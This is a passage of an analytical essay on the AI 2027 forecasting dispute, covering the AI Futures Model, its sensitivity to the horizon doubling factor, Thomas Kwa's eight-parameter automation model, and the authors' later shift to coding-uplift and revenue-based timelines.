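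Mowshowitz also proposed that modellers should have to justify a choice only if it affects the result. This rule excuses some of the faults titotal found, such as the missing range for the starting horizon. But the doubling factor and the research speed-up strongly affect the dates, so the rule still requires modellers to justify them, as Johnson demanded.

### The defence of a least bad model

In their first reply to titotal, Lifland and Kokotajlo said their forecast was "unfortunately" the best in the world and challenged others to improve on it. Lifland argued that forecasting AGI matters and that no forecast can cover all the important factors without intuitive estimates. Publishing an imperfect model lets others see the reasoning behind a date, criticise it and build on it. He regarded the AI 2027 model as the least bad one available.

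The AI Futures Project added that large errors are normal in this field. It said that correcting mistakes in one influential model of AI takeoff had moved its median for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030. Kokotajlo had also argued that Ted Sanders, a forecaster at OpenAI, was far off in his median estimate of the computing power needed to run transformative AI, which was eight to ten orders of magnitude above GPT-4's. The nine-month bug looks modest beside these examples, which also show that people should rely little on a new timeline model until others have checked it.

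The commenter who had complained about tuning did not accept the comparison with rival forecasts, arguing that the best available forecast can still be too weak to use. Mowshowitz agreed that a model must reach some minimum standard, but thought this one did. titotal declined to offer an alternative, saying it would probably be just as shaky and would only encourage overconfidence.

METR's exponential trend was a simpler alternative, and it matched the results of 2025 better than the AI 2027 curve did. It left out AI's help with research, which the AI 2027 authors were right to consider important, but it had far fewer parameters to get wrong.

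FutureSearch's praise for the benchmarks-and-gaps method is useful evidence because the company had no interest in defending 2027. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* explains why FutureSearch's median for a superhuman coder was November 2033, more than eight years away at the time, but still calls the method clever. It also says FutureSearch much prefers forecasts based on models to those based on "vibes". A model at least shows where two forecasters differ. Readers can dispute FutureSearch's longer estimates for the gaps after RE-Bench, which they couldn't do if each side had published only a date.

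The scenario has done better than its graph. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) judged that events were moving about 70% to 90% as fast as AI 2027 had predicted. If that pace held throughout, a milestone that the story places in March 2027 would arrive between about May and December of that year. This supports the authors' general expectations but not the specific model, because the scenario's date did not come from it.

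### Acting on a weak model

titotal had no quarrel with rough models as an intellectual exercise. The objection was to people making life decisions on the strength of one, which titotal had seen happen with AI 2027. In physics, titotal wrote, a model normally needs a strong conceptual justification or a good match with existing data before anyone acts on its predictions, and this one had neither. titotal advised people to choose plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty about AI and to avoid actions that would go badly wrong if they were mistaken.

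Lifland answered that nobody can avoid acting on a timeline, and Mowshowitz likewise wrote that "you don't get to punt the decisions". Lifland's example was deciding whether to go to law school, which is expensive at first and pays off over a career. A person might put the chance of AGI during the course at 10% and decide to go anyway. Anyone who refuses to consider AGI is in effect assuming that it is far away, while avoiding all such commitments in effect assumes that it may be near.

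A short calculation shows when the quality of the forecast matters in such a case. Let *V* be the net benefit of the degree if AGI comes later, *C* the net loss if it comes during the course and *p* the probability that it does. Going to law school is worthwhile if (1 − *p*)*V* is greater than *pC*, or

$$p < \frac{V}{V+C}$$

If the benefit is four times the loss, the student should enrol unless *p* is above 80%, and no correction to the AI 2027 model would change that. If the benefit and loss are equal, the threshold is 50%. Lifland's original model gave about a 55% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, and the corrected one gave about 30%. With a 50% threshold, a student who treated that milestone as AGI would have enrolled under the corrected model but not the original. Lifland is right that the student needs some probability, and titotal is right that an error in the code could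 have changed the decision.

The AI Futures Project said it agreed with the advice to choose robust plans but found it hard to apply without numbers. Extreme uncertainty could mean that AGI is equally likely in each of the next 1,000 years, which gives a 0.3% chance that it arrives during a three-year degree. It could also mean giving at least some weight to the many people at AI companies who expect AGI soon. The group considered a plan robust only if it also works when AGI arrives early. It compared its scenario to the American military's war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which help people prepare even though nobody expects them to predict the course of a war.

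The group gave another reason for publishing a model: intermediate predictions let people revise their views before AGI arrives. This may be the strongest practical argument for publishing a simulation rather than only a date. It also makes the graph a more serious mistake than the group acknowledged, because people can learn from new time-horizon measurements only if they compare them with the path the model actually implies.

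One LessWrong commenter proposed a compromise between refusing to forecast and giving a single median. A forecaster who cannot say why a median should be 40 rather than 50 should report the whole range of defensible medians. The commenter argued that experienced forecasters have good records on ordinary questions, where they get regular feedback, but that nobody gets such feedback on the arrival of AGI. Others objected that this amounts to having no median at all. Lifland agreed that the settings could not be precise, but thought the work was mainly valuable as a framework for thinking about timelines. The commenter's proposal was already partly met by the published table, which gave three forecasters' results with medians from 2027 to 2033.

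In a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, one writer accepted titotal's technical findings but disputed the advice. The writer thought that most people were reacting too little to the possibility of AGI and that titotal had addressed the few who might be reacting too much. The writer considered saving less for a few years or delaying having children a reasonable hedge, and thought a talented student who left university to work on AI safety would recover if AGI came late. Keeping one's present job also rests on an assumption, usually unstated, about when AGI will arrive.

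The author also doubted that robust plans always exist. In AI policy, someone who expects AGI within a few years might work on state laws or seek influence with the current administration, while someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade building expertise. A compromise between the two could serve neither case well. Waiting for a better forecast could also use up the years when action would matter most if AGI is near. The author granted that false alarms also do harm, especially in policy, where being wrong can damage a movement's credibility.

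These arguments justify preparing for an early AGI, but they do not depend on the AI 2027 model. Surveys of experts, METR's data or the expectations of people at AI companies would be enough to treat it as a serious possibility. The policy example strengthens the case for a reliable model, because if the best plans for early and late AGI have little in common, someone who relies on a forecast that is wrong by several years can choose the wrong career.

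## The replacement model and its most sensitive parameter

On 31 December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its two methods with a single simulation, the AI Futures Model. The new model corrects many faults critics had found and puts full automation of coding three to five years later than before. But its dates still depend heavily on the doubling factor, *d*.

The main milestone is now the automated coder (AC), an AI that could replace all of a company's human coders and, using 5% of the company's computing power, code as fast as they would without AI. This milestone is easier to reach than the superhuman coder.

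### How the new model answers the critics

The model multiplies training compute by software efficiency to get effective compute. It uses the time-horizon trend only to determine how much effective compute an automated coder needs. The user chooses a required horizon, a current doubling time and a value of *d*, and the model calculates when the trend reaches that horizon. The model has no RE-Bench stage. As effective compute grows, AIs do a larger share of coding, which speeds up the research that makes software more efficient.

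The new model also allows for diminishing returns to research. Lifland told AXRP that the old model treated an AI that doubled the speed of research as if it would double the pace of software progress for good. That ignores how discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. An AI that could speed up today's research a million times would achieve very little if methods were already close to their limits. The new rule is

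$$\frac{dS}{dt} = R\,S^{\,1-\beta}$$

where *S* is software efficiency, *R* is research effort and β determines how quickly further gains get harder. It follows that *S*^β grows in proportion to all the research effort spent so far, so a tenfold gain in efficiency takes 10^β times as much accumulated effort.

If research effort has long been doubling every year and AI suddenly doubles it once more, software efficiency in the replacement model at first improves twice as fast as before the jump. After a year it improves only a third faster than before the jump, and after two years only a seventh faster. In the April 2025 model, it would have kept improving twice as fast.

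The simulation starts in about 2012, and the authors chose β so that research since then produces the progress that actually occurred. This avoids the absurd result titotal got by running the old code backwards. AI's help now depends on how many coding tasks AIs can do, so it shrinks to nothing in earlier years and cannot slow research down. But because β was adjusted to match past progress, that match does not independently test the model. When a forum user pointed out the new model, titotal was not keen to go through it in detail but wanted the authors to validate it against real data, and had noticed no attempt to do so on a quick look.

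The presentation is also more candid. The announcement says near the top that only some of the settings have an empirical basis and the rest are intuitive guesses. Readers can change the settings on a web page and see the new dates, whereas Johnson had to rerun the old code. The model also has a range for *d*. Lifland told AXRP that he had originally set it to 0.9 because that seemed roughly reasonable.

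### Why the date moved later

To explain the shift, the AI Futures Project compared the new model with the old time-horizon-extension method, using Lifland's median settings and the old milestone, the superhuman coder. The old method gave January 2027 with superexponential growth and September 2028 with exponential growth. The new model gives December 2031. The group broke down the gap of about five years between the superexponential result and the new one as follows.

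| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less acceleration from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the horizon trend | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Including the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |

The first row combines diminishing returns with lower estimates of how much intermediate AIs speed up research. The bug in the old code explains half of the difference between the old and new estimates. The other half exists because the method Lifland had intended was also more optimistic than the new one.

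The last row reflects that faster coding is of limited use if researchers lack the chips to run their experiments. Lifland told AXRP that in the new model, even unlimited coding labour would make research only about fifteen times faster if computing power and the choice of experiments stayed the same.

The group says that better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did. It attributes 0.6 years of the delay to new measurements, which showed 80% horizons growing more slowly than its old settings implied. Most of the delay therefore came from considerations already available in April 2025.

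The new model gave Lifland a median of late 2030 for the automated coder. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes he had not found and for possible shortages of training data.

### How *d* moves the date by two decades

Thomas Kwa, who summarized the new model after talking to its authors, found it far too sensitive to the horizon trend. According to his note for METR, changing *d* alone could move the automated coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. A forum user who set *d* to 1 on the web page, making growth exponential, got 2042. Kokotajlo tried the same change with his own settings and got 2034, five years later than with superexponential growth.

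The effect is so large because the reductions in doubling time compound over many doublings. Suppose that the 80% horizon was half an hour at the end of 2025 and that its next doubling took 5.5 months. Lifland's median requirement for an automated coder was 125 years of work, or 250,000 hours, which is 19 doublings away. Each doubling takes 5.5 months if *d* is 1, but if *d* is 0.92, the nineteenth takes only 22% as long as the first. Kokotajlo's requirement of three years is between 13 and 14 doublings away, so the reductions compound fewer times.

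The date also depends on how fast effective compute grows. Like the old model, the new one assumes that growth in computing power and research staff will slow. The later the date would otherwise be, the more this slowdown delays it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a theory in which the growth rate of horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute, and finds that a slowdown in compute could delay an 80% horizon of one month by seven years.

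The table gives the results with and without a slowdown. The last column assumes, for illustration, that progress falls to a third of its present pace after 2029. All the figures leave out AI's help with research.

| *d* | Months to a 3-year horizon, steady pace | Months to a 125-year horizon, steady pace | Date of 125-year horizon, steady pace | Date of 125-year horizon, slower after 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
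| 0.8 | 26 | 27 | Spring 2028 | Spring 2028 |
| 0.9 | 42 | 48 | Late 2029 | Late 2029 |
| 0.92 | 47 | 55 | Mid-2030 | Mid-2031 |
| 0.95 | 55 | 68 | Late 2031 | Early 2035 |
| 1 | 75 | 104 | Late 2034 | Early 2044 |

At a steady pace, raising *d* from 0.8 to 1 delays the 125-year horizon by about six and a half years. The slowdown increases that delay to almost sixteen years but doesn't change the earliest dates.

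Kokotajlo replied that anyone who sets *d* to 1 and changes nothing else must mean something unusual by a horizon, since an exponential horizon never becomes infinite. He said they may also need a different requirement for the automated coder. He also pointed out that at the recent doubling time of about four months, even an exponential trend would reach his requirement in 2030.

This makes 2049 less alarming as a forecast, since few people may believe both that *d* is 1 and that an automated coder needs a 125-year horizon. It does not show which combination of values is right. Kokotajlo wrote that he was unsure whether a one-month horizon would be enough or whether an AI would need a 100-year horizon.

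New data is also unlikely to settle the value of *d* soon. Lifland told AXRP that fitting it to past horizons feels a bit like cheating, because his belief that growth will eventually be superexponential hardly depends on the current trend. Kokotajlo doubted that the faster trend since 2024 was the start of the predicted acceleration, because other benchmarks had also sped up, including ones he did not expect to grow superexponentially, and he thought the boost from reinforcement learning would fade. He also worried that METR would stop measuring horizons by 2027, and that nobody would then be able to tell the curves apart.

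The argument about infinite horizons continued. A reader told the AI Futures Project that even a godlike AI is a finite system, so its horizon would always be finite. One of the authors agreed that exponential trends are generally much more common than superexponential ones, but still thought METR's trend should be an exception. Lifland accepted in his AXRP interview that forecasts would depend on intuition until people agreed on how to extrapolate some trend and which level on it counts as an automated coder.

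### Kwa's model with eight parameters

Kwa's response was to leave time horizons out. His model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and took him about 15 hours to build and write up. It forecasts the share of AI research that AIs can do, which he calls *f*, using two equations:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\,\zeta}\, S^{\,1-\beta}$$

$$f = \sigma\big(v\,(\log CS - \log E_{hac})\big)$$

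*L* is the number of human researchers and *C* is computing power. As before, *S* is software efficiency, so *CS* is effective compute. *E*_hac is the effective compute at which AIs can do half of all research tasks.

In the first equation, people work only on the tasks that AIs cannot do. When AIs can do half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people, and when they can do 99%, it gets a hundred times as many. Kwa assumes that AIs do their tasks quickly enough never to delay the work. The exponents α and ζ are the returns to labour and computing power, respectively, and β again makes further gains harder as software improves.

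In the second equation, the share of automated tasks rises with effective compute along an S-shaped curve, approaching 100% without reaching it. The parameter *v* determines how steep the curve is and plays much of the role that *d* plays in the AI Futures Model.

Kwa based his settings on other timeline models and on conversations with colleagues, and called them educated guesses.

| Setting | Kwa's value or range |
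|---|---|
| Share of research automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Growth in software efficiency in January 2026 | 5 times a year |
| 1/*v* | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour's share of the returns, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Total returns, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human researchers | Double every year until 2029, then grow 10% a year |
| Computing power | Grows 2.6 times a year until 2029, then more slowly |

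The range for 1/*v* means that effective compute must grow by a factor of 4.5 to 67 to raise the automated share from 50% to 73%. At the midpoints of Kwa's ranges, raising the share from 37.5% to 99% takes about two million times as much effective compute. Effective compute grows by a factor of 13 per year at first (2.6 × 5), and at that rate the increase would take 5.7 years, until autumn 2031.

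The full simulation gives a median of 2032 for automating more than 99% of AI research (the note gives late 2032 in its introduction and mid-2032 in its results). This milestone differs from the automated coder because it includes research tasks other than coding.

Three of Kwa's assumptions are deliberately conservative. He assumes that automation never reaches 100%, that progress on one task cannot make up for a lack of progress on another, and that ability does not grow superexponentially unless its inputs do. The first equation also limits the effect of automation. At the midpoints of his ranges, α is about 0.21, so 99% automation multiplies research output by only 2.6 if staff and computing power stay the same. AI 2027's model had a median multiplier of 8.5 for the superhuman coder.

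Kwa's equation assumes that unlimited computing power would produce unlimited progress even with a fixed number of researchers, which favours earlier dates. Lifland considers that implausible, and the AI Futures Model does not allow it. Kwa answered that the ratio of labour to computing power changes too little during the forecast for the assumption to matter much, and Lifland accepted the simplification for a model without full automation.

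In Kwa's sensitivity tests, slow automation pushed the median into 2036 only when 1/*v* was above 3.6, while setting β to 0.9 gave 2034. He concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or someone deliberately slowed it. Lifland thought the model assigned an implausibly high probability to 99% automation before 2040. Kwa agreed that he was less certain than the model's output implied.

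The range of dates is narrower partly because the model's assumptions rule out some possibilities. Leaving out superexponential growth means the model doesn't need an estimate of *d*, but its S-curve also depends on a large extrapolation. Kwa estimated that AIs had automated between a quarter and a half of research, then extended a single curve to 99%. If the last few per cent are much harder than the curve implies, the date could be much later.

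The AI Futures Model lets automation reach 100% by aiming its S-curve at a ceiling of 105%, a figure that Kwa found somewhat arbitrary. A ceiling above 100% acts a little like a *d* below 1, since it gives the process an end. If the ceiling is *c*, automation is complete when the term inside σ reaches

$$\ln\frac{1}{c-1}$$

This is 3.0 for a ceiling of 105% and 4.6 for 101%. At Kwa's midpoint settings and initial growth rates, lowering the ceiling from 105% to 101% would delay full automation by less than two years. At exactly 100%, full automation would never happen, but AIs would still do nearly all the work at about the same time as before. The date is therefore less sensitive to the ceiling than to *d*.

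### Whether measured speed-ups narrow the range

Kwa justified his approach by arguing that researchers could measure coding uplift, the factor by which AI increases software engineers' output, and that even rough estimates of it would narrow the range of dates far more than time horizons do. Lifland doubted this when Kwa published the model.

Kwa responded with a backtest. The AI Futures Model's website put the uplift at the start of 2026 at 1.6, meaning that AI was as useful as 1.6 times as many engineers. In Kwa's model, that corresponds to an automated share of 1 − 1/1.6, or 37.5%. He assumed the share had been at most 20% a year earlier, which implies that automation rose steeply during 2025.

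If the S-curve kept that slope, AIs would automate 95% of AI research when time horizons reached about 14 years, even if horizons grew only exponentially. Kwa treated this as roughly equivalent to full automation of coding in Lifland's model. Because 14 years is much shorter than Lifland's requirement of 125 years, Kwa argued that the automated coder should arrive before about 2045, and that forecasters should give less weight to dates like 2049.

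Lifland replied that there was very little evidence about current uplift, the trend it follows or the shape of the automation curve. He doubted that uplift would give much tighter ranges, but accepted that it might do as well as horizons or slightly better. He also noticed that the 1.6 on the website was out of date and that the model's median was 1.8. The table shows how much such a correction matters by scaling Kwa's result of 14 years to other values of uplift, keeping his 20% for the start of 2025.

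| Uplift at the start of 2026 | Share automated | Years to 95% at the 2025 pace | Horizon at 95% automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 29% | 8.2 | About 100,000 years |
| 1.6 | 37.5% | 3.9 | 14 years |
| 1.8 | 44% | 2.7 | About 1 year |

An uplift of 1.4 instead of 1.8 changes the required horizon by a factor of about 100,000, so Lifland was right that the estimates were too rough to determine that horizon. The dates differ much less, by between five and six years. This supports Kwa's view that extrapolating automation directly is better than converting it into a time horizon.

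Both agreed that uplift could plausibly be the better basis by the end of 2026 if the data improved. But when Lifland spoke on the AXRP podcast, the interviewer, who then worked at METR, said that METR could hardly measure uplift any more because developers did not want to work without AI. Lifland called this "really sad" because he had hoped to rely on uplift in a later version of the model.

### The authors' turn to uplift

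In April 2026 the AI Futures Project shortened the current doubling time in its model from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, and Kokotajlo lowered his required horizon from three years to one. The list of changes did not include *d*. In the simple calculation above, with a *d* of 0.92, these two changes bring Kokotajlo's date forward by 11 to 15 months, which would explain most of the shift in his median that spring. They also make his date less sensitive to *d*. With a one-year horizon and a 4-month doubling time, switching from 0.92 to exponential growth delays it by 16 months, compared with 28 under the earlier values.

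Four months later the AI Futures Project conceded that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses". It said that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and that people strongly disagree about how superexponential the trend is. Both problems had been central to the dispute. The group kept the method but added two others, based on coding uplift and on the leading AI company's revenue. The update's three authors all gave uplift the most weight.

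The group also published a simple version of the uplift method. It assumes that uplift minus one, which is the gain from using AI, doubles at regular intervals. If uplift is *U*₀ now, the gain doubles every *T* months and an automated coder requires an uplift of *U*_AC, the wait is

$$t = T\,\log_2\frac{U_{AC}-1}{U_0-1}$$

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. The gain (uplift minus 1) must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, until about May 2028. Using the full model's median requirement of 32 delays the date by less than four months, so the threshold matters far less than it does for horizons.

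This is Kwa's S-curve in another form. In his model uplift equals 1/(1 − *f*), so the gain (uplift minus one) equals *f*/(1 − *f*), which grows exponentially as long as effective compute grows at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's required uplift of 20 corresponds to 95% automation in Kwa's model. They disagree mainly about speed. Kwa's range for 1/*v* implies that the gain doubles every 5 to 14 months at the growth rates of early 2026, so Kokotajlo's doubling time of 5 months is at the fast end.

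Kokotajlo's evidence for that speed came largely from surveys of Anthropic's employees, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, the gain (uplift minus 1) doubled about every two months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the AI in the later survey, was ahead of the long-term trend, and then to 5 months in deference to other researchers. He argued that employees' tendency to exaggerate would not affect the growth rate much unless the exaggeration had grown. That is true if they always exaggerate the gain by the same factor. But part of the rise may come from differences between the surveys, because the first figure was a median among heavy users of Claude Code only and the second was a geometric mean.

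The starting value is just as uncertain. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound was 1.04. It came from a METR study, but METR considered the study's estimates too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04 instead of 2 would move his date to spring 2030.

The revenue method fits an exponential curve to revenue as a function of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the authors guessed how much the leading company would be earning when it first had an automated coder. All three methods gave similar dates, which they found somewhat encouraging. This is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the settings for all three. The authors admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland saw results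 from the simple uplift model before choosing his own uplift settings.

One reader of the update questioned whether uplift measures the right thing. A company can dismiss its programmers only if AIs can work without them, and a large speed-up for people who use AI doesn't show that they can. Under Kwa's formula, people still do 5% of the tasks when uplift is 20. If those tasks are essential, a company that dismissed its engineers would lose everything the AIs produce, however fast they are.

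The better model also has not brought its authors' forecasts closer together. A reader commented on the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates for AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything had not converged, although Kokotajlo's was by then less than two and a half years away. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. The AI Futures Project had published no further timelines update by late November 2026.
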